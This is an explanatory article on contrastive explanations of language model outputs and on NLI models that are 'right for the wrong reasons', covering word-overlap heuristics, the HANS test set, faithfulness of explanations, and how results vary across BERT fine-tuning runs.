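# Contrastive explanations of language model predictions and the "right for the wrong reasons" problem

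## What it means to explain a choice, and to be right for the wrong reason

A language model is a computer program that computes how probable each possible next word is, given some text. Training on large amounts of text, rather than a programmer, sets the millions or billions of numerical weights that determine these probabilities, and a person cannot simply read the model's rules from the weights. Research on explanation tries to find which parts of the input or computation produced a given output. A contrastive explanation answers the narrower question of why the model gave one output rather than another that the questioner names.

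Such explanations matter most when a model is right for the wrong reasons, meaning that it reaches correct answers by a rule that fails outside the usual cases. Such a model can have excellent test scores, but an explanation is supposed to show how it reached its answers.

### From text to probabilities

Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, give a compact description that fits most text classifiers, which are models that sort texts under a fixed set of labels. An encoder, the many-layered part of the network, turns the input text into a vector *h*, a list of *d* numbers. A final layer then multiplies *h* by a matrix *W* that has one row for each possible output:

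*z* = *W h*

Each entry *z*ᵢ is a logit, the raw score of output *i*, and it can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

Suppose a classifier with three labels computes the logits 3, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are about 20.1, 2.7 and 1, which sum to 23.8, so the probabilities are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. When we divide the first probability by the second, the sum cancels and leaves exp(*z*₁ − *z*₂). The ratio therefore depends only on the difference between those two logits. Here the difference is 2, so the first label is about 7.4 times as probable as the second.

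A language model ends in the same two steps but has far more outputs, usually tens of thousands. Each output is a token (a word or piece of a word). A selection procedure picks one token and adds it to the text, then the model runs again on the longer text.

### Two foils, two answers

*Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) uses the input "Can you stop the dog from ___". GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, continues it with "barking". Standard methods for explaining this output give each input word a saliency score, a number for how much the word contributed. They usually give the highest score to the last word, "from". This is reasonable because "from" takes a verb in "-ing" here, which excludes "bark" and "barked" but not "crying" or "walking".

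The model's output, "barking", is the target (some papers call it the fact), and the alternative is the foil. With "crying" as the foil, Yin and Neubig's scores highlight "dog", because crying is not typical of dogs. With "walking" as the foil, they highlight "stop". Dogs walk as readily as they bark, but people want barking stopped. The scores only mark words, and the explanation that "stop" matters because it favours verbs with negative connotations is the researchers' suggestion.

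The example also shows why the problem is worse for language models than for classifiers. A prediction of the next word determines its part of speech, number, tense and meaning at once, and a single set of scores mixes the evidence for all of these. If a film review classifier has only two labels, the foil for "positive" must be "negative", whereas a language model has tens of thousands of possible foils for each word it predicts.

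### "Why P rather than Q"

The idea is older than its use on neural networks. Miller (2018), in *Contrastive Explanation*, traces it to the philosopher Garfinkel and his story about the bank robber Willie Sutton. When a journalist asked Sutton why he robbed banks, he reportedly replied that banks were where the money was. This is a good answer to why he robbed banks rather than something else, but the journalist presumably wanted to know why he robbed rather than not robbing at all.

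Lipton (1990), in a paper also titled *Contrastive Explanation*, starts from the view that to explain an event is to give information about its causes. An event has many causes, and Lipton's Difference Condition, which Miller adopts, uses the foil to select among them. To explain why P happened rather than Q, one cites a cause of P that has no corresponding event in the history of Q's not happening. This excludes causes common to both. In an example from Jacovi and colleagues, a company hires a candidate. Her application is one cause of the hiring, but it doesn't explain why the company hired her rather than rejecting her, because she would also have had to apply to be rejected. If the foil is a rival candidate with the same degree, the degree doesn't explain the choice either.

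Logits allow a numerical version of this. In an invented example, "from" raises the logits of "barking" and "crying" by 4 each, so it adds nothing to their difference, while "dog" raises the first by 3 and the second by 1, so it adds 2. This matches Lipton's condition only imperfectly, because his condition is all or nothing, while contributions to a logit difference come in degrees and some favour the foil. In *Making a Difference*, Lipton says his account leaves open what an explanation requires when there are several causal differences and some work against others.

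A second and larger gap is that Lipton's account works best with two actual cases, while a model that continues one sentence provides only one. In Lipton's example, Smith had untreated syphilis and developed paresis, and Jones had neither. In the model, both logits come from the same input and the same run. This is closer to Lipton's thermometer, where the mercury rose rather than fell because the temperature rose, and he concedes that the idea of an absent corresponding event does not apply there. Anyone who wants a contrastive explanation of a language model's prediction therefore has to supply the comparison, either by dividing the logit difference among the parts of the one input or by constructing a second input.

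Psychological research also supports the claim that ordinary explanation works by contrast. Miller's review of the social science, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), concludes that people ask why when something surprises them, and that the foil is what they had expected. They mostly leave the foil unsaid and rely on the listener to infer it. In an example from *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), "Elmo drank the water because he was thirsty" is a good answer to why Elmo drank the water rather than nothing, but a poor answer to why he drank water rather than tea. Naming the foil removes this ambiguity. Explanations of models can be ambiguous in the same way because, as Jacovi and colleagues point out, the reader may have a different foil in mind from the one the explanation addresses.

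Not all philosophers accept the contrastive view. Temple argued that "why P rather than Q?" is the ordinary question "why P and not Q?". Lipton replied that an answer to the ordinary question would have to explain both halves in full, which is more than the questioner wants. Van Bouwel and Weber hold that some why-questions, typically those asked out of curiosity, have no foil. According to *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018), Ruben thinks that traditional theories can handle contrast without special treatment. This disagreement matters little for the study of language models, where a foil is useful if it makes the answer shorter or clearer, and experiments can test whether it does. Findings about how people explain things to one another make it reasonable to expect that a foil will help, but they do not settle the question.

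### Contrastive and counterfactual explanations

A contrastive explanation leaves the input unchanged and explains why the model predicts the target rather than the foil. A counterfactual explanation, as Yin and Neubig use the term, is a change to the input that would make the model more likely to predict the foil. The terms are easy to confuse because a foil is also something that did not happen. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* defines a foil as an outcome that did not occur, whereas a counterfactual in causal reasoning is a situation in which the cause did not occur.

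Contrastive and counterfactual explanations overlap in practice. In *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MICE)*, Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020) treat a small edit to the input as a contrastive explanation if it aims to change the prediction to a particular alternative, the foil. In their example, the question is "Where can you find a clean pillow case that is not in use?" and the answer is "the drawer". If the foil is "on the bed", the edit deletes "not". If the foil is "in the laundry hamper", the edit changes "clean" to "dirty". Each edit is counterfactual because it changes the input, and contrastive because it helps explain why the answer is "the drawer" rather than the foil.

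Scores on the original words estimate which of them mattered to the model's answer, but don't show how much of the input would have to change to change that answer. An edit shows one change that is enough. Other edits might also have been enough, and the words it leaves in place may or may not have mattered.

### A task with three answers

Much of the evidence that models can be right for the wrong reasons comes from natural language inference (NLI), the task of judging how one sentence, the premise, relates to another, the hypothesis. The premise entails the hypothesis if the hypothesis must be true whenever the premise is true, and contradicts it if the hypothesis must be false whenever the premise is true. Otherwise, the pair is neutral. The following pairs come from MNLI, a collection for training and testing models introduced in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding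 through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017).

| Label | Premise | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | At 8:34, the Boston Center controller received a third transmission from American 11 | The Boston Center controller got a third transmission from American 11. |
| Neutral | I am a lacto-vegetarian. | I enjoy eating cheese too much to abstain from dairy. |
| Contradiction | Met my first girlfriend that way. | I didn't meet my first girlfriend until later. |

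The labels reflect ordinary reading rather than strict logic, and people sometimes disagree. One annotator marked the lacto-vegetarian pair as entailment.

Williams and colleagues took premises from ten kinds of text, including government documents, fiction, travel guides and telephone calls. For each premise, a paid crowdworker wrote three hypotheses: one definitely correct, one that might be correct and one definitely incorrect. The training set has 392,702 premise-hypothesis pairs from five of the ten genres. The test set has 20,000 pairs, half of them "matched" (from the same five genres) and half "mismatched" (from the other five). Four more workers labelled each test pair, and the majority decided its label.

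### Right for the wrong reason

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, give the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge". The correct label is entailment. A model could predict this label by working out who paid whom, or simply by answering "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise. Changing the premise to "The actor was paid by the judge" and keeping the hypothesis distinguishes the two methods, because the word-matching rule still predicts entailment although the label is no longer correct. McCoy and colleagues built a test set, HANS, around such cases.

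Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce the loss, a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the correct labels. If a simple rule already gives the right label for nearly all the training pairs it covers, very few pairs remain that could push the weights towards a better rule.

A rule of this kind is a shortcut, meaning that it predicts the label in the training data but is not a valid way to do the task. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a toy example in which a small network was trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers moved the shapes around, its accuracy fell to chance, because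 it had learned the positions. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the original pictures, since the moons were smaller than the stars.

No test on pictures with the original arrangement could have exposed this. If a shortcut and a valid rule give different answers on a share *ε* of the inputs from a source, their expected accuracies on that source can differ by at most *ε*. For the stars and moons, *ε* is zero. In natural text it is usually small but positive. If the rules disagree on one pair in a thousand, a test of 20,000 pairs contains about 20 on which they differ. Someone who already suspected the shortcut could pick out and examine those pairs, but they would hardly affect the overall score.

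The mismatched half of the MNLI test set may not avoid this problem, even though its genres do not appear in training, because crowdworkers wrote its hypotheses from the same instructions. If people tend to write a false sentence by adding a "not", as the contradiction in the table does with "didn't", they will do so for both a travel guide and a letter. McCoy and colleagues note that "not" is frequent among the contradictions in standard NLI training sets, so a model might learn to answer "contradiction" whenever it appears. The strongest model that Williams and colleagues tested on MNLI scored 72.3% on the matched pairs and 72.1% on the mismatched ones. What it had learned carried over to new genres, as it would whether the model had learned to reason or had learned the crowdworkers' habits.

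### Faithful and plausible explanations

If accuracy cannot reveal a model's method, the right kind of explanation might. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two qualities that researchers often conflate. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computed. Plausibility is how convincing people find it, which in practice means how well it matches the reasons they would give themselves. A second program trained on human-written explanations to write a reason for each prediction will produce plausible text, but nothing in how it is built ties that text to the model's computation. In the example of the judge and the actor, it might write that the passive and active sentences describe the same payment. That would justify the label very well but misdescribe a model that only checks for shared words.

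Jacovi and Goldberg think that an explanation that is plausible but not faithful may be the worst kind. Their example is a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with reasons that the judge takes to be the model's own. They also argue that people's ratings of explanations measure plausibility and cannot measure faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would not need the explanation.

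Explanations can also help people work better without being faithful to how the model made its decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust outputs with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlighting had no connection to how the model decided. Testing faithfulness requires experiments on the model itself, such as deleting the words that an explanation ranks highest and checking whether the output changes. Even then, Jacovi and Goldberg expect explanations to be faithful only to a degree, since any explanation simplifies what it explains.

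When a model relies on a bad rule, a faithful explanation should look implausible to an expert. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because the disease is more common among some hospitals' patients than others'. A faithful explanation of one of its correct diagnoses would mark the metal token. A radiologist would find that absurd, which would expose the fault before the classifier was used at a new hospital. An explanation that marked a cloudy patch of lung instead would earn the radiologist's trust and hide the problem.

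The metal token is an easy case because no sound diagnosis would depend on it. The word-overlap rule in NLI is harder because, in the example about the judge and the actor, faithful scores would mark "judge", "actor" and "paid", the same three words that a person reasoning correctly about the payment would mark.

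## Three syntactic heuristics in judging whether one sentence follows from another

Early evidence of shortcuts in NLI came from models trained on hypotheses without their premises. Without the premise, a model should do little better than always giving the most common label, a baseline that scores about 35% on MNLI. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on only the words and pairs of adjacent words in the hypotheses. It correctly labeled 53.9% of the matched MNLI test pairs and 67.0% of the test pairs in SNLI, an older collection whose premises are photo captions. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network on the hypotheses of ten NLI datasets. It beat the most-common-label baseline on six of them, including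 SNLI (69.0%) and MNLI (55.5%). Researchers still use such models to show that a dataset contains clues to its labels, as in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026).

Gururangan and colleagues call these clues annotation artifacts and trace them to the habits of crowdworkers. Words such as "nobody", "never" and "nothing" suggest contradiction. "Because" suggests a neutral pair, since people often invent a plausible reason that the premise doesn't mention. In SNLI, general words such as "animal" and "outdoors" suggest entailment. The instructions to crowdworkers may have prompted these words, since the sample premise had two dogs running through a field and the sample entailed hypothesis was "There are animals outdoors". Even the most indicative words are fairly rare, so the hypothesis-only classifier must have used many weak clues. The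 best model they tested that also saw the premises scored 87.6% on the matched MNLI pairs that the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and 64.1% on those it got wrong.

A hypothesis-only model cannot use word overlap, because overlap is a relation between two sentences. But Gururangan and colleagues found that overlap is related to the label in SNLI, where 8.8% of entailed hypotheses contain only words from their premise, against 0.2% of neutral and contradictory ones. Workers may have written many entailed hypotheses by deleting words from the premise. If the three labels are equally common, a hypothesis with no new words is about 22 times as likely to be entailed as not.

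### Three nested rules

McCoy and colleagues predicted that models trained on such data would adopt three heuristics. Under the lexical overlap heuristic, a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words. Under the subsequence heuristic, a premise entails any unbroken run of its words. Under the constituent heuristic, a premise entails any of its constituents, the phrases and clauses that form complete units in its grammatical analysis.

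| Heuristic | Premise | Hypothesis | Is the heuristic right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The lawyer was advised by the actor. | The actor advised the lawyer. | Yes |
| Lexical overlap | The doctors visited the lawyer. | The lawyer visited the doctors. | No |
| Subsequence | Angry tourists helped the lawyer. | Tourists helped the lawyer. | Yes |
| Subsequence | The senator near the lawyer danced. | The lawyer danced. | No |
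| Constituent | The lawyer knew that the judges shouted. | The judges shouted. | Yes |
| Constituent | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. | The actor slept. | No |

The constituent heuristic is a special case of the subsequence heuristic, because every constituent is an unbroken run of words. The subsequence heuristic is in turn a special case of the lexical overlap heuristic, because every such run consists of words from the premise. "The actor slept" falls under all three. "The lawyer danced" is an unbroken run but not a constituent, because "the lawyer" belongs with "near" in the premise. "The lawyer visited the doctors" falls only under lexical overlap, because it reuses the premise's words in a different order. A model that follows the overlap heuristic should therefore fail on all the pairs marked "No", but the constituent heuristic alone would not make a model fail on the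 pair that swaps the lawyer and the doctors.

### Why training would favour the rules

McCoy and colleagues counted the MNLI training pairs in which each heuristic applies. The overlap counts include the subsequence pairs, which in turn include the constituent pairs.

| Heuristic | Pairs where it is right | Pairs where it is wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 2,158 | 261 | 89% |
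| Subsequence | 1,274 | 72 | 95% |
| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 | 95% |

Suppose a model answers "entailment" whenever the overlap heuristic applies and labels every other pair correctly. It will be wrong on 261 of 392,702 training pairs, or less than 0.07%. These errors are too few to change the model's weights much.

Even the 261 pairs may be weak evidence against the heuristic. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, such as "I don't care" and "I care". A model could get these right with one more shortcut, answering "contradiction" whenever a negation disappears, and still use the overlap heuristic for everything else. That leaves 128 pairs, about one in 3,000, such as "A subcategory of accuracy is consistency" followed by "Accuracy is a subcategory of consistency".

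McCoy and colleagues think such pairs are rare because of how crowdworkers write hypotheses, so other datasets collected in the same way should have the same gap. *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (2020) similarly suggests that workers may have reused the premise's words to save effort when writing an entailed hypothesis.

The overlap heuristic applies to only 2,419 training pairs, about 0.6% of the total. If the test pairs resemble the training pairs, these three heuristics can explain only a small part of the high NLI test scores that McCoy and colleagues suggest may come from invalid heuristics rather than deeper understanding. The limit would not hold if models also used a looser version of the overlap heuristic, in which more overlap makes entailment more likely.

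### How HANS works

HANS stands for Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems. For each heuristic, McCoy and colleagues wrote five templates where the heuristic gives the right label and five where it gives the wrong one. They generated 1,000 pairs from each of the 30 templates. One subsequence template has the premise "The N₁ P the N₂ V" and the hypothesis "The N₂ V", where N stands for a noun, P for a preposition and V for a verb. It produces pairs such as "The lawyer by the actor ran" and "The actor ran". No hypothesis in the overlap templates is an unbroken run of words from its premise, and none in the subsequence templates is a constituent of its premise, so both groups test cases that the narrower heuristics do not cover.

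The researchers also tried to rule out other reasons a model might get an answer right or wrong. A model could reject "The book read the student" just because books don't read. So they built HANS mostly from a vocabulary in which every noun makes sense as the subject of every verb and the object of every transitive verb, and checked their additions by hand.

They also controlled for verb frequency, using only verbs that occur at least 50 times in the MNLI training set in each construction the test needed. "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" does not entail "The doctor believed the lawyer", but a model could hardly learn this if its training data contained "believed" only with a simple object, as in "I believed the man".

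HANS has two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because the line between neutral and contradiction is often unclear. For example, given the premise "The judge helped the actor", the sentence "The actor helped the judge" is strictly neutral, since each may have helped the other. But many readers would take the premise to suggest that the actor did not help the judge. The researchers counted both "neutral" and "contradiction" as non-entailment when scoring the models.

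A model that always follows the heuristics gets every pair right in one half of HANS and every pair wrong in the other. Its overall accuracy is 50%, the same as random guessing, so the heuristics are visible only when the two halves are scored separately.

### Four models and their scores

McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MNLI. The Decomposable Attention model (DA) matches words between the two sentences and ignores their order. ESIM reads the words in sequence. SPINN combines words into phrases using a grammatical tree supplied with the sentence. BERT, the strongest of the four on MNLI, had already learned from a very large body of text by predicting hidden words and judging whether two sentences belonged together, and the researchers then fine-tuned it (trained it further) on MNLI. They expected DA to favour the overlap heuristic, sequence models the subsequence heuristic and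 tree-based models the constituent heuristic.

The table gives each model's accuracy in percent.

| Model | MNLI test | Overlap, entailed | Subsequence, entailed | Constituent, entailed | Overlap, not entailed | Subsequence, not entailed | Constituent, not entailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| ESIM | 77 | 98 | 100 | 99 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| SPINN | 67 | 96 | 96 | 93 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
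| BERT | 84 | 95 | 99 | 98 | 16 | 4 | 16 |

On the non-entailed pairs, nine of the twelve scores are below 10% and none is above 16%, although guessing would give 50%. Every model did badly on all three kinds of pair, so the expected match between heuristics and architectures mostly did not appear. DA has no information about word order, so it must treat all three kinds as lexical overlap. ESIM has that information but scored no better.

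BERT did worse on the subsequence pairs than on the constituent pairs, even though the constituent heuristic is a special case of the subsequence heuristic. McCoy and colleagues suggest that their subsequence templates may be harder, or that BERT may follow a broad rule with some exceptions.

BERT's accuracy varied widely between templates, which the averages don't show. On conjunctions, where "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" does not entail "The actor saw the doctor", it was right 39% of the time. On subject-object swaps, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge", it was never right. In sentences with "if" or "unless", neither clause need be true, but BERT got this right only about half the time for the clause after "if" or "unless" and never for the main clause.

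Much of BERT's apparent success on the non-entailed conjunction pairs, where its accuracy was 39%, comes from a lower tendency to answer "entailment" to any conjunction. It answered "entailment" on 61% of these pairs and on 77% of the entailed ones, such as "The secretaries saw the scientists and the actors" and "The secretaries saw the actors". Its 77% accuracy on the entailed pairs was well below its usual level.

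These failures could come from the architectures, the training data or both. SPINN did better than DA and ESIM on the subsequence and constituent pairs after training on the same data, so MNLI must contain some evidence against the heuristics, and a suitable architecture can use it. BERT's score of zero on the swaps suggests a problem with the data. Goldberg had shown in 2019 that the same version of BERT was good at making verbs agree with their subjects, which requires some ability to tell subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues think fine-tuning on a much smaller dataset is unlikely to have removed that ability. They think that BERT probably had the information but that MNLI did not show how it bears on entailment.

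### How people did

McCoy and colleagues tested whether HANS was simply hard by trying it on crowdworkers and on three linguists who knew nothing of the project. The linguists averaged 97% accuracy and the crowdworkers 76%, whereas crowdworkers in an earlier study had scored 92% on MNLI pairs. The crowdworkers were about equally accurate on entailed pairs (75%) and non-entailed pairs (77%). A person who followed the heuristics would have done far better on the entailed pairs, as the models did.

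The crowdworker figures exclude 105 of the 200 participants, whom the researchers discarded for missing at least one of ten easy control questions. Five of these questions repeated the premise as the hypothesis, and five negated it, as in "The doctor did not see the lawyer". The overlap heuristic gives the right answer when the sentence is repeated and does not apply when it is negated, because the negated sentence contains words that are not in the premise. Someone who relied on the heuristic could therefore have passed all ten, so the filter probably did not produce the balance by removing such people.

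People make some of the same mistakes as the models. In a 2001 experiment by Christianson and colleagues, some participants who read "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic" answered yes when asked whether Jerry had played the violin. HANS has a subsequence template with the same structure.

### Retraining on pairs like those in HANS

McCoy and colleagues tested whether adding evidence against the heuristics to MNLI would help. They generated 30,000 new pairs from the HANS templates, none of them in HANS itself, and added them to MNLI, making the training set about 8% larger. After retraining, BERT's accuracy on all six parts of HANS rounded to 100%, and ESIM did almost as well. DA reached only 26% on the non-entailed overlap pairs because it doesn't use word order and so cannot distinguish the visitor from the person visited. Accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs barely changed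 for BERT (84.1% to 84.4%) and ESIM (77.3% to 77.6%), but it fell for DA (72.4% to 66.0%) and SPINN (67.0% to 63.9%).

A model could score 100% by memorising 30 templates, so the researchers retrained the models five more times, each time leaving out six templates and testing on those six. Some of BERT's gains carried over. Its accuracy on subject-object swaps rose from 0% to 100%, though it had seen no such swaps in training. For other constructions, looking only at the gain can be misleading. The table gives BERT's accuracy in percent, first after training on MNLI alone, then after training with HANS-like pairs that excluded the template being tested.

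| Construction left out | Entailed, MNLI only | Entailed, with other HANS-like pairs | Not entailed, MNLI only | Not entailed, with other HANS-like pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening adverb ("certainly"; "probably") | 100 | 96 | 8 | 84 |
| Clause after a verb ("remembered that"; "said that") | 99 | 43 | 22 | 98 |
| Opening clause ("because"; "unless") | 100 | 3 | 50 | 100 |
| Passive | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

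BERT seems to have learned something useful about adverbs. It accepted the inference from "Certainly the lawyers advised the manager" to "The lawyers advised the manager", and usually rejected the equivalent inference with "Probably". But it scored 100% on clauses after "unless" and 3% on clauses after "because". It had switched from predicting "entailment" to predicting "non-entailment" for nearly every example with an opening clause of this kind, whichever word introduced it.

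McCoy and colleagues left entailed passives out of training in one run and non-entailed passives out in another, and BERT scored zero on the missing type both times. In neither run had it learned how a passive sentence relates to an active one. When the entailed passives were missing, BERT still saw many non-entailed ones, and they think it learned that a passive premise means non-entailment. When the non-entailed passives were missing, it answered "entailment" every time.

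The researchers also tested BERT on pairs by Dasgupta and colleagues, in which the premise compares two things and the hypothesis swaps them. The vocabulary differs from that of HANS, which contains no comparisons. On non-entailed pairs, BERT's accuracy rose from 28% to 73% when the sentences were short, but only from 26% to 33% when they were long. McCoy and colleagues suspect that accuracy rose less on long sentences because most HANS sentences are short.

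### Whether failing HANS reveals the rule

A model that follows the heuristics would answer "entailment" throughout HANS, and in 2019 the models nearly always did. *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (2019) describes a classifier built to fit word overlap, which also did not identify any of the non-entailed pairs in HANS. But a model that relies on something other than overlap might also fail on those pairs.

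A model that relies on these heuristics may not have had the data to learn anything better. Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2019) argue in *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference* that a test is fair only if the training data contain enough to support the generalisation it requires. To learn what "if A then B" means, for instance, a model must see whether the sentence is true for each of the four combinations of true and false for A and B. The paper formally defines a training set as fair if a simple learner that memorises each step of such a calculation can solve the whole task.

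MNLI is not guaranteed to be a fair training set for HANS. The control on verbs ensures that models have seen each verb in the right constructions, but not that they have seen labelled pairs showing what follows from those constructions. Even fair data may not be enough, since the standard neural networks that Geiger and colleagues tested failed on artificial data that was provably fair.

HANS pairs also differ from the training pairs. *A Generative Approach for Mitigating Structural Biases in Natural Language Inference* (2021) notes that training sentences often have 20 or 30 tokens with only one or two in common, whereas HANS sentences are shorter and share all but one or two. Models often do badly on unfamiliar input for reasons unrelated to any particular shortcut. However, the heuristics explain why nearly all the errors go in the same direction, which neither a lack of data nor unfamiliar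 input does.

Human-written text with high word overlap can help separate the effect of overlap from that of unfamiliar sentences. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, compared BERT's accuracy on non-entailed HANS pairs with its accuracy on non-entailed MNLI pairs in which more than 80% of the hypothesis's words occur in the premise. Accuracy was 12.9% on the HANS pairs and 82.5% on the MNLI pairs. They conclude that part of the failure on HANS may come from constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as passives and sentences that begin with "probably".

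But "more than 80%" combines complete overlap with nearly complete overlap, which are very different. In *Looking at the Overlooked*, Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022) trained BERT on MNLI and tested it on SNLI pairs, grouped by the share of the hypothesis's words that occur in the premise. These are the accuracies, in percent, for some of the groups.

| Share of words in the premise | Entailed pairs | Non-entailed pairs |
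|---|---|---|
| All | 99.7 | 13.3 |
| 80% to under 100% | 92.9 | 83.0 |
| 40% to under 60% | 74.2 | 91.9 |
| Above 0% but under 20% | 55.5 | 96.7 |

When every word of the hypothesis also appeared in the premise, BERT did about as badly on sentences written by crowdworkers as on HANS. In one such pair, a young lady hugs an old man in the premise and a young man hugs him in the hypothesis. The odd templates in HANS therefore cannot fully explain BERT's failures there. But when the hypothesis had even one new word, accuracy on non-entailed pairs was usually high, which Rajaee and colleagues take to narrow what HANS tests. They also found a reverse bias in pairs with little overlap, where BERT wrongly rejected nearly half of the entailed pairs. This fits the looser version of the heuristic, in which overlap makes BERT more likely to predict entailment but does not settle the answer. That version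 could affect far more than 0.6% of MNLI pairs.

The jump from 13% to 83% also suggests a rule that McCoy and colleagues did not test. A model might check for a word in the hypothesis that clashes with the premise or adds to it, such as "women" where the premise has "men", and output "entailment" if there is none. On HANS, this rule gives the same answers as the overlap heuristic because nearly every word in the hypothesis is already in the premise. But a model using it would be comparing meanings, which is part of doing the task properly, and its only mistake would be ignoring how the words are arranged. HANS cannot distinguish the two rules, so only evidence from inside the model could show which one it computes.

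Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020) object in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* that counting answers over a whole test set gives little evidence of how a model reached any one of them. They used influence functions, which estimate how much the model's confidence in one prediction would change if a given training pair were removed. If BERT exploits overlap, the training pairs with the most influence, for or against a prediction, should be those with high overlap. Han and colleagues measured this tendency with a coefficient that would be zero if overlap were irrelevant.

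For 30 HANS pairs, the coefficient averaged 0.00328 where BERT answered "entailment" and 0.00330 where it answered "non-entailment". Training pairs with high overlap seem to have mattered just as much when BERT did not give the answer the heuristic predicts. For 50 ordinary MNLI pairs, the coefficient was 0.00065, which is unsurprising if few of those pairs had high overlap. Han and colleagues add that this pattern is necessary but not sufficient for concluding that a model exploited overlap. A model that understood word order might have learned it from much the same training pairs, since word order matters most when sentences share their words.

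Reliance on overlap is not a fault in itself. Joshi and colleagues distinguish two ways in which a feature can matter to a label, here written in simplified form:

PN = *P*(*Y*(*X* ≠ *x*) ≠ *y* | *X* = *x*, *Y* = *y*)

PS = *P*(*Y*(*X* = *x*) = *y* | *X* ≠ *x*, *Y* ≠ *y*)

Here *Y*(…) is the correct label the example would have if the feature *X* were changed. PN, the probability of necessity, is the chance that an example with the feature and the label would lose the label if the feature changed. PS, the probability of sufficiency, is the chance that an example with neither would gain the label if it gained the feature.

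Word overlap has a high probability of necessity (PN) for entailment. "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the doctor" but not "The actor paid the guard". Its probability of sufficiency (PS) is lower, since the words also overlap in the non-entailed half of HANS. A competent reader therefore also depends on the shared words, and goes wrong only by treating them as sufficient. Shortcuts are usually tested by changing the feature and checking that the prediction stays the same, but that test doesn't work here because the prediction should change.

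*Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* (2018) had already varied overlap without changing the correct label, by adding "and true is true" to the end of each MNLI hypothesis. This lowers the overlap but makes the sentences unnatural. HANS instead keeps overlap at its maximum and varies the label. Something else in the sentences must then change, and each such change introduces grammar that the model may not have learned.

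A good score on HANS can also have more than one explanation. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) reports that models that avoid the constituent heuristic tend to do worse on ordinary MNLI pairs, and conjectures that they have failed to learn syntax rather than found a better strategy. A model that does not represent clauses as units cannot apply the constituent heuristic, so it may reject "The actor slept" without having learned what "if" means.

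## Whether the heuristics persist across training runs, repairs and larger models

Training a neural network involves chance, so two trained copies of BERT may behave differently on HANS. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times to measure this variation. Every run used the same pretrained weights and training pairs, and the runs differed only in the order of the pairs and the random starting weights of the final layer.

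### The same test score with different rules

The 100 models performed similarly on ordinary MNLI pairs, with accuracy between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, any two models gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs. All 100 models labeled the same 6,526 of the 9,815 pairs correctly, and all 100 mislabeled another 526. The models differed more on HANS, as the table shows (accuracy in percent).

| Part of HANS | Lowest model | Mean | Highest model |
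|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap, entailed | 93 | 96 | 98 |
| Subsequence, entailed | 98 | 99 | 100 |
| Constituent, entailed | 96 | 99 | 100 |
| Overlap, not entailed | 5 | 28 | 55 |
| Subsequence, not entailed | 1 | 5 | 14 |
| Constituent, not entailed | 3 | 13 | 24 |

Among the non-entailed pairs, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% on subject-object swaps and from 4% to 76% on pairs such as "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors" and "The doctors saw the manager". The better models had learned something about sentence structure that the worse ones had not. If they had only answered "entailment" less often, they would also have made errors on the entailed pairs, where no model scored below 93%.

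Such different models can have the same MNLI score because very few MNLI pairs contradict the overlap heuristic. If these pairs are as rare in the test set as in the training set, only six or seven of the 9,815 test pairs do. Getting all of them right instead of all wrong would raise a model's score by less than 0.1 percentage points, while the 100 models' scores differed by up to 1.2 points.

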